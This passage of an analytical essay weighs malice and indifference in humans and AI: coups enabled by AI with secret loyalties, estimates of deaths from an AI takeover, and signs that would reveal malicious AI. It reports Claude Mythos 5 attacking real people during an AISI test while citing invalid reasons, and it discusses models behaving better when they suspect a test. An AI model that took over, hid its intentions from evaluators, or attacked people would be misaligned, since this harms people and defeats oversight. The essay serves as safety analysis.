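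That last figure probably overstates how many people are sadists. Someone who agreed may have been thinking of a murderer or a violent former husband, in which case the motive is closer to revenge than sadism. It is also easy to agree with a sentence in a questionnaire. But people often conceal dark traits, and those who conceal them best may be the most dangerous.

### How such people get power

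Even if only one person in a hundred is dangerous in this way, the proportion among the powerful may be higher. Narcissists and Machiavellians tend to want power more than other people do, and they have fewer scruples about how they get it. Political upheaval probably helps them, because it puts people who are reluctant to murder or betray their rivals at a disadvantage. *What is malevolence?* reports that candidates for Germany's state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale of the Dark Factor. Impulsive psychopaths are more likely to end up in prison than in political office, so Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who combine callousness with self-control. Such people can be hard to recognise. Churchill, for example, said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin.

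It is harder to show how much leaders' traits matter. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. Political instability may also both help cruel people gain power and cause atrocities by itself. Althaus and Baumann are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders make wider dangers, such as wars between great powers, more likely.

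### Without helpers and without an heir

Even dictators have needed soldiers and civil servants, some of whom might refuse an order. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence. Leaders could replace their staff with AIs loyal only to them. Someone in charge of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into AI systems, such as military robots that others believed were safe. Or a few officials could keep the best systems for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to themselves until they were strong enough to take over. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects the most likely to try, and thinks such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

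The report is about seizing power for any purpose. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay that covers both fanatics and malevolent people, suggests that they might be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup. They would differ more in what they did afterwards. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post, argues that as hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos models spread, a smaller group will be able to disrupt a country at a critical moment. That would still fall far short of replacing the government.

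In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter pointed out that a successful coup would be good news in one respect, because AIs capable of taking over a country would have handed power to the person who told them to do it. The commenter also thought that such an attempt would make it much easier for an AI with goals of its own to take over, because the plotters would have to trust their AIs to seize power and could not easily use other people to control them.

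The need for helpers has limited who can seize power more than it has limited what rulers do with it, since Hitler, Stalin and Mao all found plenty of people to carry out their orders. Death and foreign invasion have been more reliable limits on such rulers, as Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and invasions removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. The essay on fanaticism finds no case of internal protest overthrowing one of the most totalitarian regimes.

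AI might remove these limits too. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient superintelligent AI and the technology to copy a human mind into a computer, where it could live indefinitely. If such a ruler controlled the whole Earth, nobody would be left to restrain any sadistic tendencies. Nobody knows whether copying a mind this way is possible, but a ruler might also live much longer through advances in medicine, or leave the government to AIs instructed never to change it.

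### How many victims would a sadist want?

A person who wanted to torment digital minds would not need to rule a country. If 10^15 operations a second are enough for one human-like mind, a computer that performs 10^21 could run a million of them.

But a sadist might have little use for a million victims. *What is malevolence?* lists as an open question whether powerful sadists would want to cause suffering they could not observe. If they wanted only suffering they could watch, their time would limit the number of victims. A sadist who spent one minute on each victim could watch fewer than a thousand in a waking day. The victims' pain would probably have to be real, since experiments suggest that it matters to sadists whether another person is actually suffering. An AI could perhaps satisfy a sadist with convincing puppets that felt nothing, but it would have to lie to the sadist about whether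 they felt pain.

Vengeance could lead to far more suffering than sadism. People who think suffering is deserved don't need to watch it, and they may want every guilty person to suffer, however many there are.

### Building a hell

Retributivism is the view that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer, even if their suffering doesn't reduce future crime. Most people probably hold this view to some extent, but they apply it to a fairly small number of serious offenders and don't want the punishment to last forever. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the researchers' criteria for inclusion. One question was whether people should create hell if it did not exist, "to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".

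The researchers counted only those who agreed, who also chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and who said elsewhere that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserved this. By this measure, 11–14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan wanted a hell, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Religion can't be the whole explanation, because most people in Britain and China are atheists or agnostics.

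The figures are weak evidence of what anyone would do. The respondents did not represent their countries, many contradicted themselves, and people answering online surveys for money often click through without much thought. Many more people will agree that there should be a hell than would help to build one. The wish for a hell also correlated only weakly with sadism (0.25, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), which suggests that many of these respondents were thinking about justice and would not have enjoyed the punishment.

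Retributivism is still malice towards anyone the believer considers guilty, because it values that person's suffering for its own sake. The believer may be generous and even self-sacrificing towards everyone else. The essay describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. Fanatics can count a very wide range of people as guilty. Stalin had Trotskyists killed, though they were communists too, and ISIS murdered Muslims it considered insufficiently pious. Members of a movement may also compete to prove their loyalty by demanding crueller punishments, until anyone who proposes a simple execution looks like a traitor.

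Some people hope that an AI could avoid this by giving its owners what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't work on fanatics, because many of them would wish to become more devout and unwavering, and would regard any change of mind as a betrayal. Althaus, in *David Althaus's Shortform*, suggests that some would sooner use AI to make reality fit their beliefs than give them up. For example, a believer who had expected a hell and found none might have one built. This is very speculative. The essay says there is no known case of a serious theologian proposing such a thing, and that most believers would consider it blasphemous for people to take over God's judgement.

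### Do tyrants want torment?

Most tyrants have apparently wanted control, wealth or land, and used cruelty to get them. One commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gave the example of the Mongols, who wanted an empire and did not think their enemies were evil. The commenter blamed such conquests on imbalances of power, and thought ideology was often incidental. A commenter on *What is malevolence?* argued that colonialism lasted roughly as long as it benefited the colonisers, whether they were kind or cruel. Another critic of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that people who consider themselves rational and benevolent can also support mass violence, citing the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged.

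The essay replies that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, though it concedes that all of them had other causes too. It also argues that the Nazi camps and Stalin's Gulag inflicted more suffering than deterrence or social control required. That is hard to establish, because excess can itself serve to terrify people. Stalin's police also had a purpose in torturing prisoners, which was to get confessions, although the confessions were false.

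The reply about the future is stronger. A conqueror who only wants control has no reason to torment people once control is secure. If keeping a population obedient takes 3 units of resources with torture and 1 with AI surveillance, the conqueror will give up torture. But suppose a ruler also hates some defeated enemies and would spend up to 1 unit to see them suffer. This ruler won't torture them if the jailers, guards and risk of revolt are together worth 10 units, but will if AIs can do it for half a unit, even with no more hatred than before.

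Past rulers' cruelty mostly served a purpose, which is a good reason to think that a typical dictator with powerful AI would oppress people without tormenting them forever. But the historical record is a poor guide to the exceptions. When cruelty took a lot of resources, a ruler with a mild wish for revenge behaved much like one with no such wish, so we can't tell from history how many there were of each.

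### Whom should the machine refuse?

An AI that obeys everyone has no malice, but it is only as safe as the person giving the orders. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* concludes that solving AI alignment will not necessarily lead to a good future, because some human values may be incompatible with one. Yudkowsky's limited AI, which avoids anything its operators have not approved, would not prevent torture if they approved of it.

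An AI that refuses cruel orders needs values or prohibitions that its user can't override. To apply them, it has to recognise what people find unbearable, and a sign error in its objective could make it try to cause those things instead of preventing them. Its judgement could also be wrong, and if it didn't let people correct it, they might be stuck with the mistake.

However, refusing is much safer than taking charge. If an AI declines to run a torture chamber and otherwise does nothing, people keep all their power over it except the power to make it do that. Such an AI could manage with a strong aversion to a few kinds of action, as Carlsmith recommends, without a complete account of what is good. An AI that deceived its operators or seized control to protect the victims would rely far more on its own judgement, and a mistake could amount to an AI takeover.

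Developers currently build models that follow most instructions but refuse some harmful ones. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, which the essay on fanaticism considers a promising way to discourage hatred and punitiveness. The essay warns that other companies may have different priorities, and mentions the Grok chatbot's "MechaHitler" episode. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such efforts are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices.

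Forethought recommends a more specific rule, that an AI should never help with a coup, even if government officials or its developer's executives ask it to. An AI that refused to break the law would also refuse to take part in a coup, but it might still serve a dictator who was already in power and could rewrite the law.

Refusal also protects people from a model's users better than from whoever trains it. OpenAI made a version of GPT-4o that answered every request, and a cruel government with its own model could do the same. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose safeguards that don't depend on the AI's values. Outsiders would check systems for secret loyalties, several parties would have access to the most advanced ones, and governments would buy AI for critical uses from more than one independent provider. A would-be dictator would then have to control several companies' systems, and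 people at any of them might notice.

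## What each picture predicts for humanity, and the warning signs

A dictator with an obedient AI would still want subjects, but an AI that had seized power for itself might not. People's fate would then depend on how much weight the AI gives to their welfare and how much of its own goal it would lose by sparing them. While an AI still needs people, its attitude to them may be hard to see.

| The AI's attitude to people | While it still needs them | Once its power is secure |
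|---|---|---|
| Wants them to suffer | may hide this and treat them well | keeps them alive and torments them |
| Wants them gone | may hide this and treat them well | kills them, even at some loss to its other goals |
| Indifferent | keeps useful people alive, and hurts them when that helps | kills them or lets them die |
| Cares slightly | much like the indifferent AI | may spare them if it loses very little by doing so |

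The first two rows both describe malice, and they correspond to Aristotle's angry man and his hater. Only the first leads to anything like Ellison's story. The second ends in extinction, as indifference probably would, so extinction alone would not show whether the AI had hated people or had only wanted the land. The death toll would not show this even if a few people survived, because AM kept only five people alive out of billions, which makes its toll nearly the same as the paperclip maximizer's.

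### How many people would die?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people an AI takeover would kill in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as fairly low-effort. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of all living people to die on average, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He counts some changes to people as death, such as rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI. He considers three causes of these deaths.

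The first is industrial growth. An AI with complete power and no reason to keep people alive would probably kill them as a by-product, for instance by boiling the oceans. But Greenblatt thinks moving people into shelters first would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Leaving the Earth intact would take a larger share, though probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and keeping only the digital copies might take a trillionth.

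He gives about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to keep people alive. That reason might be kindness or trade. The AI might meet aliens who offer something in exchange for living humans, or it might strike a kind of bargain with distant agents by reasoning about what they would do. In the comments under the post, he guessed that trade accounts for about 60% of his confidence and kindness for 40%.

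A slight reason might not be enough. The AI could be so impatient that a month's delay matters to it, or it could be racing other AIs and unable to delay at all. It might also never act on the reason, since people and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities even when doing so takes few resources. Greenblatt gives these problems about a 20% chance, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the slight reason exists and suffices. After allowing for AIs that care much more, or that do not want to grow quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

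The second cause is the takeover itself, because killing people might help an AI win or keep power. If growth does not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. One reader thought this was too low, because an AI could start a nuclear war with faked messages. Greenblatt replied that such a war would probably kill fewer than a quarter of people, and that human coups usually kill few. Another reader pointed out that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI with enough robots would not need one.

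The third cause is an AI that wants people dead or drastically changed. People appear throughout an AI's training, so its preferences might end up being about them. Greenblatt thinks this unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its preferences would probably settle on something less specific than the people who happen to be alive now. He gives this cause an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

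The three extinction figures add up to 24%, and active motives account for about a sixth of that total. Malice accounts for even less, because an AI that rewired people to make them approve of it would not necessarily want them to be worse off. But an estimate of deaths is a poor measure of malice, because it would not count an AI that kept everyone alive in torment. Greenblatt says outcomes worse than death are possible, for instance if an AI used harm to people as a threat, but he does not estimate how likely they are.

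### Half of humanity is an unlikely number

An average death toll of 50% could mean that half of humanity usually dies, or that everyone dies half the time. John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, argued that intermediate death tolls are improbable. He compared AI takeover to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but roughly half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces a crash that half the passengers survive.

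Levin also expects that people would fight back desperately if they saw that an AI's factories were about to boil the oceans. They would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids limit deaths until they fail, and after that deaths can rise very suddenly.

He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny number of people in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Given a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die. That figure follows if none of the 63% involves a takeover and the outcomes in the 8% kill half of humanity on average, since 29 + 4 is 89% of 37.

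The argument about resistance is convincing for an AI that people could still hurt, but less so for one so far ahead that resistance would not inconvenience it. Greenblatt thinks an AI that far ahead could spare people while giving up almost nothing.

Levin's other objection bears more directly on malice. Greenblatt's AI works out what it would lose by sparing people and acts on that calculation. Levin argues that when today's AIs defy people, it is usually because they have slipped into a confused or "self-consciously malicious persona", and that a more advanced AI might do the same. He imagines one whose physics experiment upsets its whole understanding of the world and jolts it into killing everyone, even at great risk to itself. "Usually" seems too strong, because Anthropic found no malice in the break-ins by its models. But if Levin is even partly right, an AI could destroy humanity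 during a brief period of something like hatred.

### Would slight care be enough?

Christiano made the case for slight care in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, two years before Greenblatt's post. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of what humanity has to spend is about $100 a year. He thinks most societies would gladly spend much more than that on many things, including respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Even a tiny preference about people would outweigh such a small gain in resources.

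But the preference could also be malicious. In the first worked example, an AI with c = −0.005 killed people because tormenting them would have taken too much away from its project. If keeping eight billion people in misery took only a billionth of an AI's resources, far weaker malice would be enough to make it torment them, by the same argument that slight care would be enough to make it save them. Christiano thought some reasons for killing people were likelier than complete indifference, including the possibility that AIs "may just not like humans very much".

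Soares replied to Greenblatt that any weak preference about humans would probably become distorted, and that something other than the people now alive would probably satisfy it better. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* develops this reply with the example of conservationists, who want to preserve nature but might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they had the technology, because they have other preferences too. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise edit people to suit its other preferences.

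One of Greenblatt's readers added that an AI would learn to care about people in the right way only if developers had done alignment very well, in which case it probably wouldn't have taken over. This reader put the chance of even slight care at 10–15%, including the possibility of trade with aliens. Greenblatt's own guess was 85%, and his estimate depends heavily on it. If we use 12% instead and change nothing else, the chance that a slight reason exists and suffices falls from about 70% to about 10%, and industrial growth would kill most people in roughly nine takeovers out of ten.

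The reader's argument is strong against care that developers deliberately build into an AI, but weaker against care that the AI absorbs from human writing. Absorbed care could be too weak to prevent a takeover and still make the AI reluctant to kill everyone.

### A share or a fixed amount?

Another objection is that even an AI that cared slightly about people would not give them a billionth of its resources. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than putting 1% toward apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a living humanity to a dead one, but still prefer gaining another galaxy to keeping humanity alive.

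Suppose that sparing humanity would delay an AI enough to lose it a billionth of the resources within its reach, and that it values humanity's survival as much as one galaxy. If it could reach only our own galaxy, with its hundred billion or so stars, it would lose about 100 stars by sparing people, and it would spare them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, uses an estimate of about 4 billion reachable galaxies. With that many in reach, the AI would lose about four galaxies to the delay, so it would kill people even though its values were the same.

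Greenblatt answered that he meant a different sort of caring, in which an agent accepts small sacrifices when it makes an actual decision, without first working out how large the universe is. He suggested that even people who try to maximise the total good would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. He accepted that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to give special treatment to the humans using some of it.

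An AI that has learned an ordinary human scruple against killing might spare people even if it is hugely ambitious, but one that compares whole futures and chooses the best would have to value people very highly to spare them. Present language models look more like the first kind, because they refuse particular acts. Training them on longer and longer projects could push them towards the second, and nobody knows whether their scruples would last.

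### Alive, but in what condition?

If slight care did save people, they might live fairly well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity will probably survive, but with a sliver of the universe's resources and no chance of ever getting more. On that view, life on that sliver would be comfortable. Farm animals suffer because people extract something from them, but a fully developed superintelligence would have no use for people and so no reason to run anything like a factory farm. If it cared about us roughly as much as we would care about a newly discovered civilisation of intelligent octopuses, it could give us a good life at almost no loss to itself.

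A reader called this balance fragile, because an AI that valued people slightly less would let them die out and one that valued them slightly more would share power. The essay's author also conceded that a stingy AI could preserve "humanity" without preserving anyone now alive. It could keep some genetic data and a copy of the internet, then restart the species when that was more convenient.

*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* is much gloomier. It argues that "keep humans alive" is a far simpler goal to give a machine than "let humans flourish", and that there are a vast number of possible futures in which people survive without flourishing. An AI that wanted control above all could keep people as a resource and make their lives unbearable, which the essay compares to factory farming.

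The size of that space is weak evidence, for the same reason that counting possible goals is. The essay concedes that suffering is less likely than extinction, but recommends talking about suffering anyway, on the grounds that powerful people have stopped listening to warnings about death.

The two essays disagree about whether people would be useful to an AI, and both could be right at different times. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* gives the example of Hernán Cortés, who was competing with other Spaniards to conquer the Aztecs and used torture to break local resistance while he needed something from his victims. AIs competing for human labour could do the same, whatever they thought of people. Once machines did all the work, that motive would disappear, and the remaining danger would come from threats between AIs, useful simulations of people, or real malice.

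An AI that cares slightly about people could also produce bad outcomes. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an AI that builds people a small world and satisfies all their apparent wishes there, including spiteful and vengeful ones, which fill it with pain. A second AI grants any wish, and destroys humanity when somebody wishes for that. A third counts all animals as people and makes a paradise for nematodes because there are more of them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these only as illustrations, and their "real expectation" is that no AI will start down this path.

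### Signs to look for

Since the outcomes differ so much, it would help to know early which kind of AI people were dealing with. A threat or a cruel act may look the same whatever the motive, so the useful signs are those that are much more likely under one motive than under the others.

| Sign | If the AI is malicious | If it is indifferent | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| It expresses hatred | likely, unless it has a reason to hide it | unlikely, unless frightening people helps | a hostile persona, sarcasm, narrow fine-tuning |
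| It does harm at a cost to its own task | expected | not expected | a mistake, revenge, or an attempt to look dangerous |
| It goes on doing harm that no longer serves its task | expected | not expected | momentum, or a warning to others |
| It pursues its task recklessly | possible | expected | some care for people combined with bad judgement |
| It cooperates quietly until its power is secure | expected if it can plan | expected if it can plan | it really does care |

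Of the first three warning signs, expressed hatred attracts the most attention but is probably the least informative, because a network can readily produce hateful language. Examples include Sydney's threats and the cruel answers that models gave after training on faulty code.

Harm that hinders an AI's task is much better evidence of malice than harm that helps the task. Suppose an AI managing a warehouse can finish its work an hour sooner by locking the staff out of a heated room. If it does, it may simply not care about them. If it instead stops working and spends an hour finding a way to lock them out, indifference does not explain its behaviour. Investigators would still have to rule out that the AI mistakenly believed locking the door was part of its job.

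Testers can check for the third sign by removing the reason for the harm and seeing whether the harm stops. When Anthropic gave a model an acceptable way to quit a broken task, the model often quit, but sometimes it kept going because it had already started. A single failure to stop is therefore not enough to show malice. An AI that repeatedly sought out new victims after its task had ended would be far more worrying.

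Recklessness is the best-documented warning sign. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. An AI that knowingly causes harm for the sake of its task is behaving as if it is indifferent to the harm, or cares too little to stop.

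Years of helpful behavior from an AI would be little evidence for either picture, because it could behave that way whether it loved people, hated them or wanted to use their atoms.

The motive may not matter to someone deciding whether to switch a system off. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* proposes that if an AI makes threats, simulates pain or manipulates people's emotions to keep control, regulators should treat that as a failure in itself rather than a sign of a later one. The motive matters more in deciding what to do next. An indifferent AI should stop hurting people if it no longer gains anything by it, but a malicious one would still want to hurt them.

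### How much should a hateful outburst change our minds?

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after some new evidence. Let M mean that a model has a lasting preference for people to be worse off, and let H mean that it produces a hateful outburst during a long series of tests. Then

P(M given H) = P(H given M) × P(M) / [P(H given M) × P(M) + P(H given not M) × P(not M)]

Suppose that one model in 1,000 is malicious, that half of malicious models would produce an outburst, and that 5% of other models would too, because they slip into a hostile role. These figures are invented. The rule gives

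0.5 × 0.001 / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0099

or about 1%. It is easier to follow with 100,000 models. A hundred of them are malicious, and 50 of those have an outburst. Of the other 99,900, about 4,995 have one. So 50 of the 5,045 models that rant about humanity really are malicious.

The outburst has made malice ten times as likely. That would justify a serious investigation, but about 99% of the models that behave this way are still not malicious. Someone who starts out thinking malice is 10% likely should end up more worried, because the same outburst raises that figure to about 53%.

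The answer also depends on how well the model can hide malice. If malicious models can conceal their hatred, perhaps only 2% of them will have an outburst, compared with 5% of other models. That is two of the 100 malicious models, and the probability of malice after an outburst falls to 0.04%, below the starting 0.1%. A capable AI that announces its hatred is then less than half as likely as the average model to be malicious, though it may still be dangerous.

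Now suppose that 20% of malicious models would keep hurting people after it had stopped being useful, but only 0.1% of other models would. Of the 100,000 models, 20 malicious ones and about 100 others would show this sign, so the probability that a model showing it is malicious rises to about 17%. Fewer malicious models show this sign than have an outburst, but it is far more informative because other models show it so rarely.

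The two signs, outbursts and pointless harm, may not be independent, because a model playing a villain might do both as part of the same performance. If they were independent, a model that showed both would have about a 67% chance of being malicious. But if all the pointless harm by non-malicious models came from ones that also had outbursts, that chance would be only about 9%. Testers would learn more by checking whether the behaviour persists when they change the prompt, the persona and the task.

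### When the model suspects a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from 凤凰网科技.

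The model was right, and noticing a test is not a sign of bad intentions, but it matters if noticing changes the model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) discusses a different set of tests, in which Anthropic looked at the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of them, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to influence a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

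Suppose we think a model is equally likely to care about people or be indifferent to them, and that a caring model passes 99% of safety tests. An indifferent model passes whenever it adjusts its behaviour for a test, and half the time otherwise. If it adjusts in 96% of tests, it passes 98% of them, and a pass raises our confidence that the model cares from 50% to only 50.3%. If it adjusts in 43% of tests, it passes about 72%, and a pass raises our confidence to 58%. The 96% case is probably too pessimistic, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without changing its behaviour.

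Bad behaviour in a test is still more informative than good behaviour, because a model trying to look safe would have every reason to behave well when it suspected that someone was watching. A model that attacks in a test may say it did so only because it thought nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such attacks as important evidence anyway, since Mythos 5 gave the same excuse when its targets were real people.
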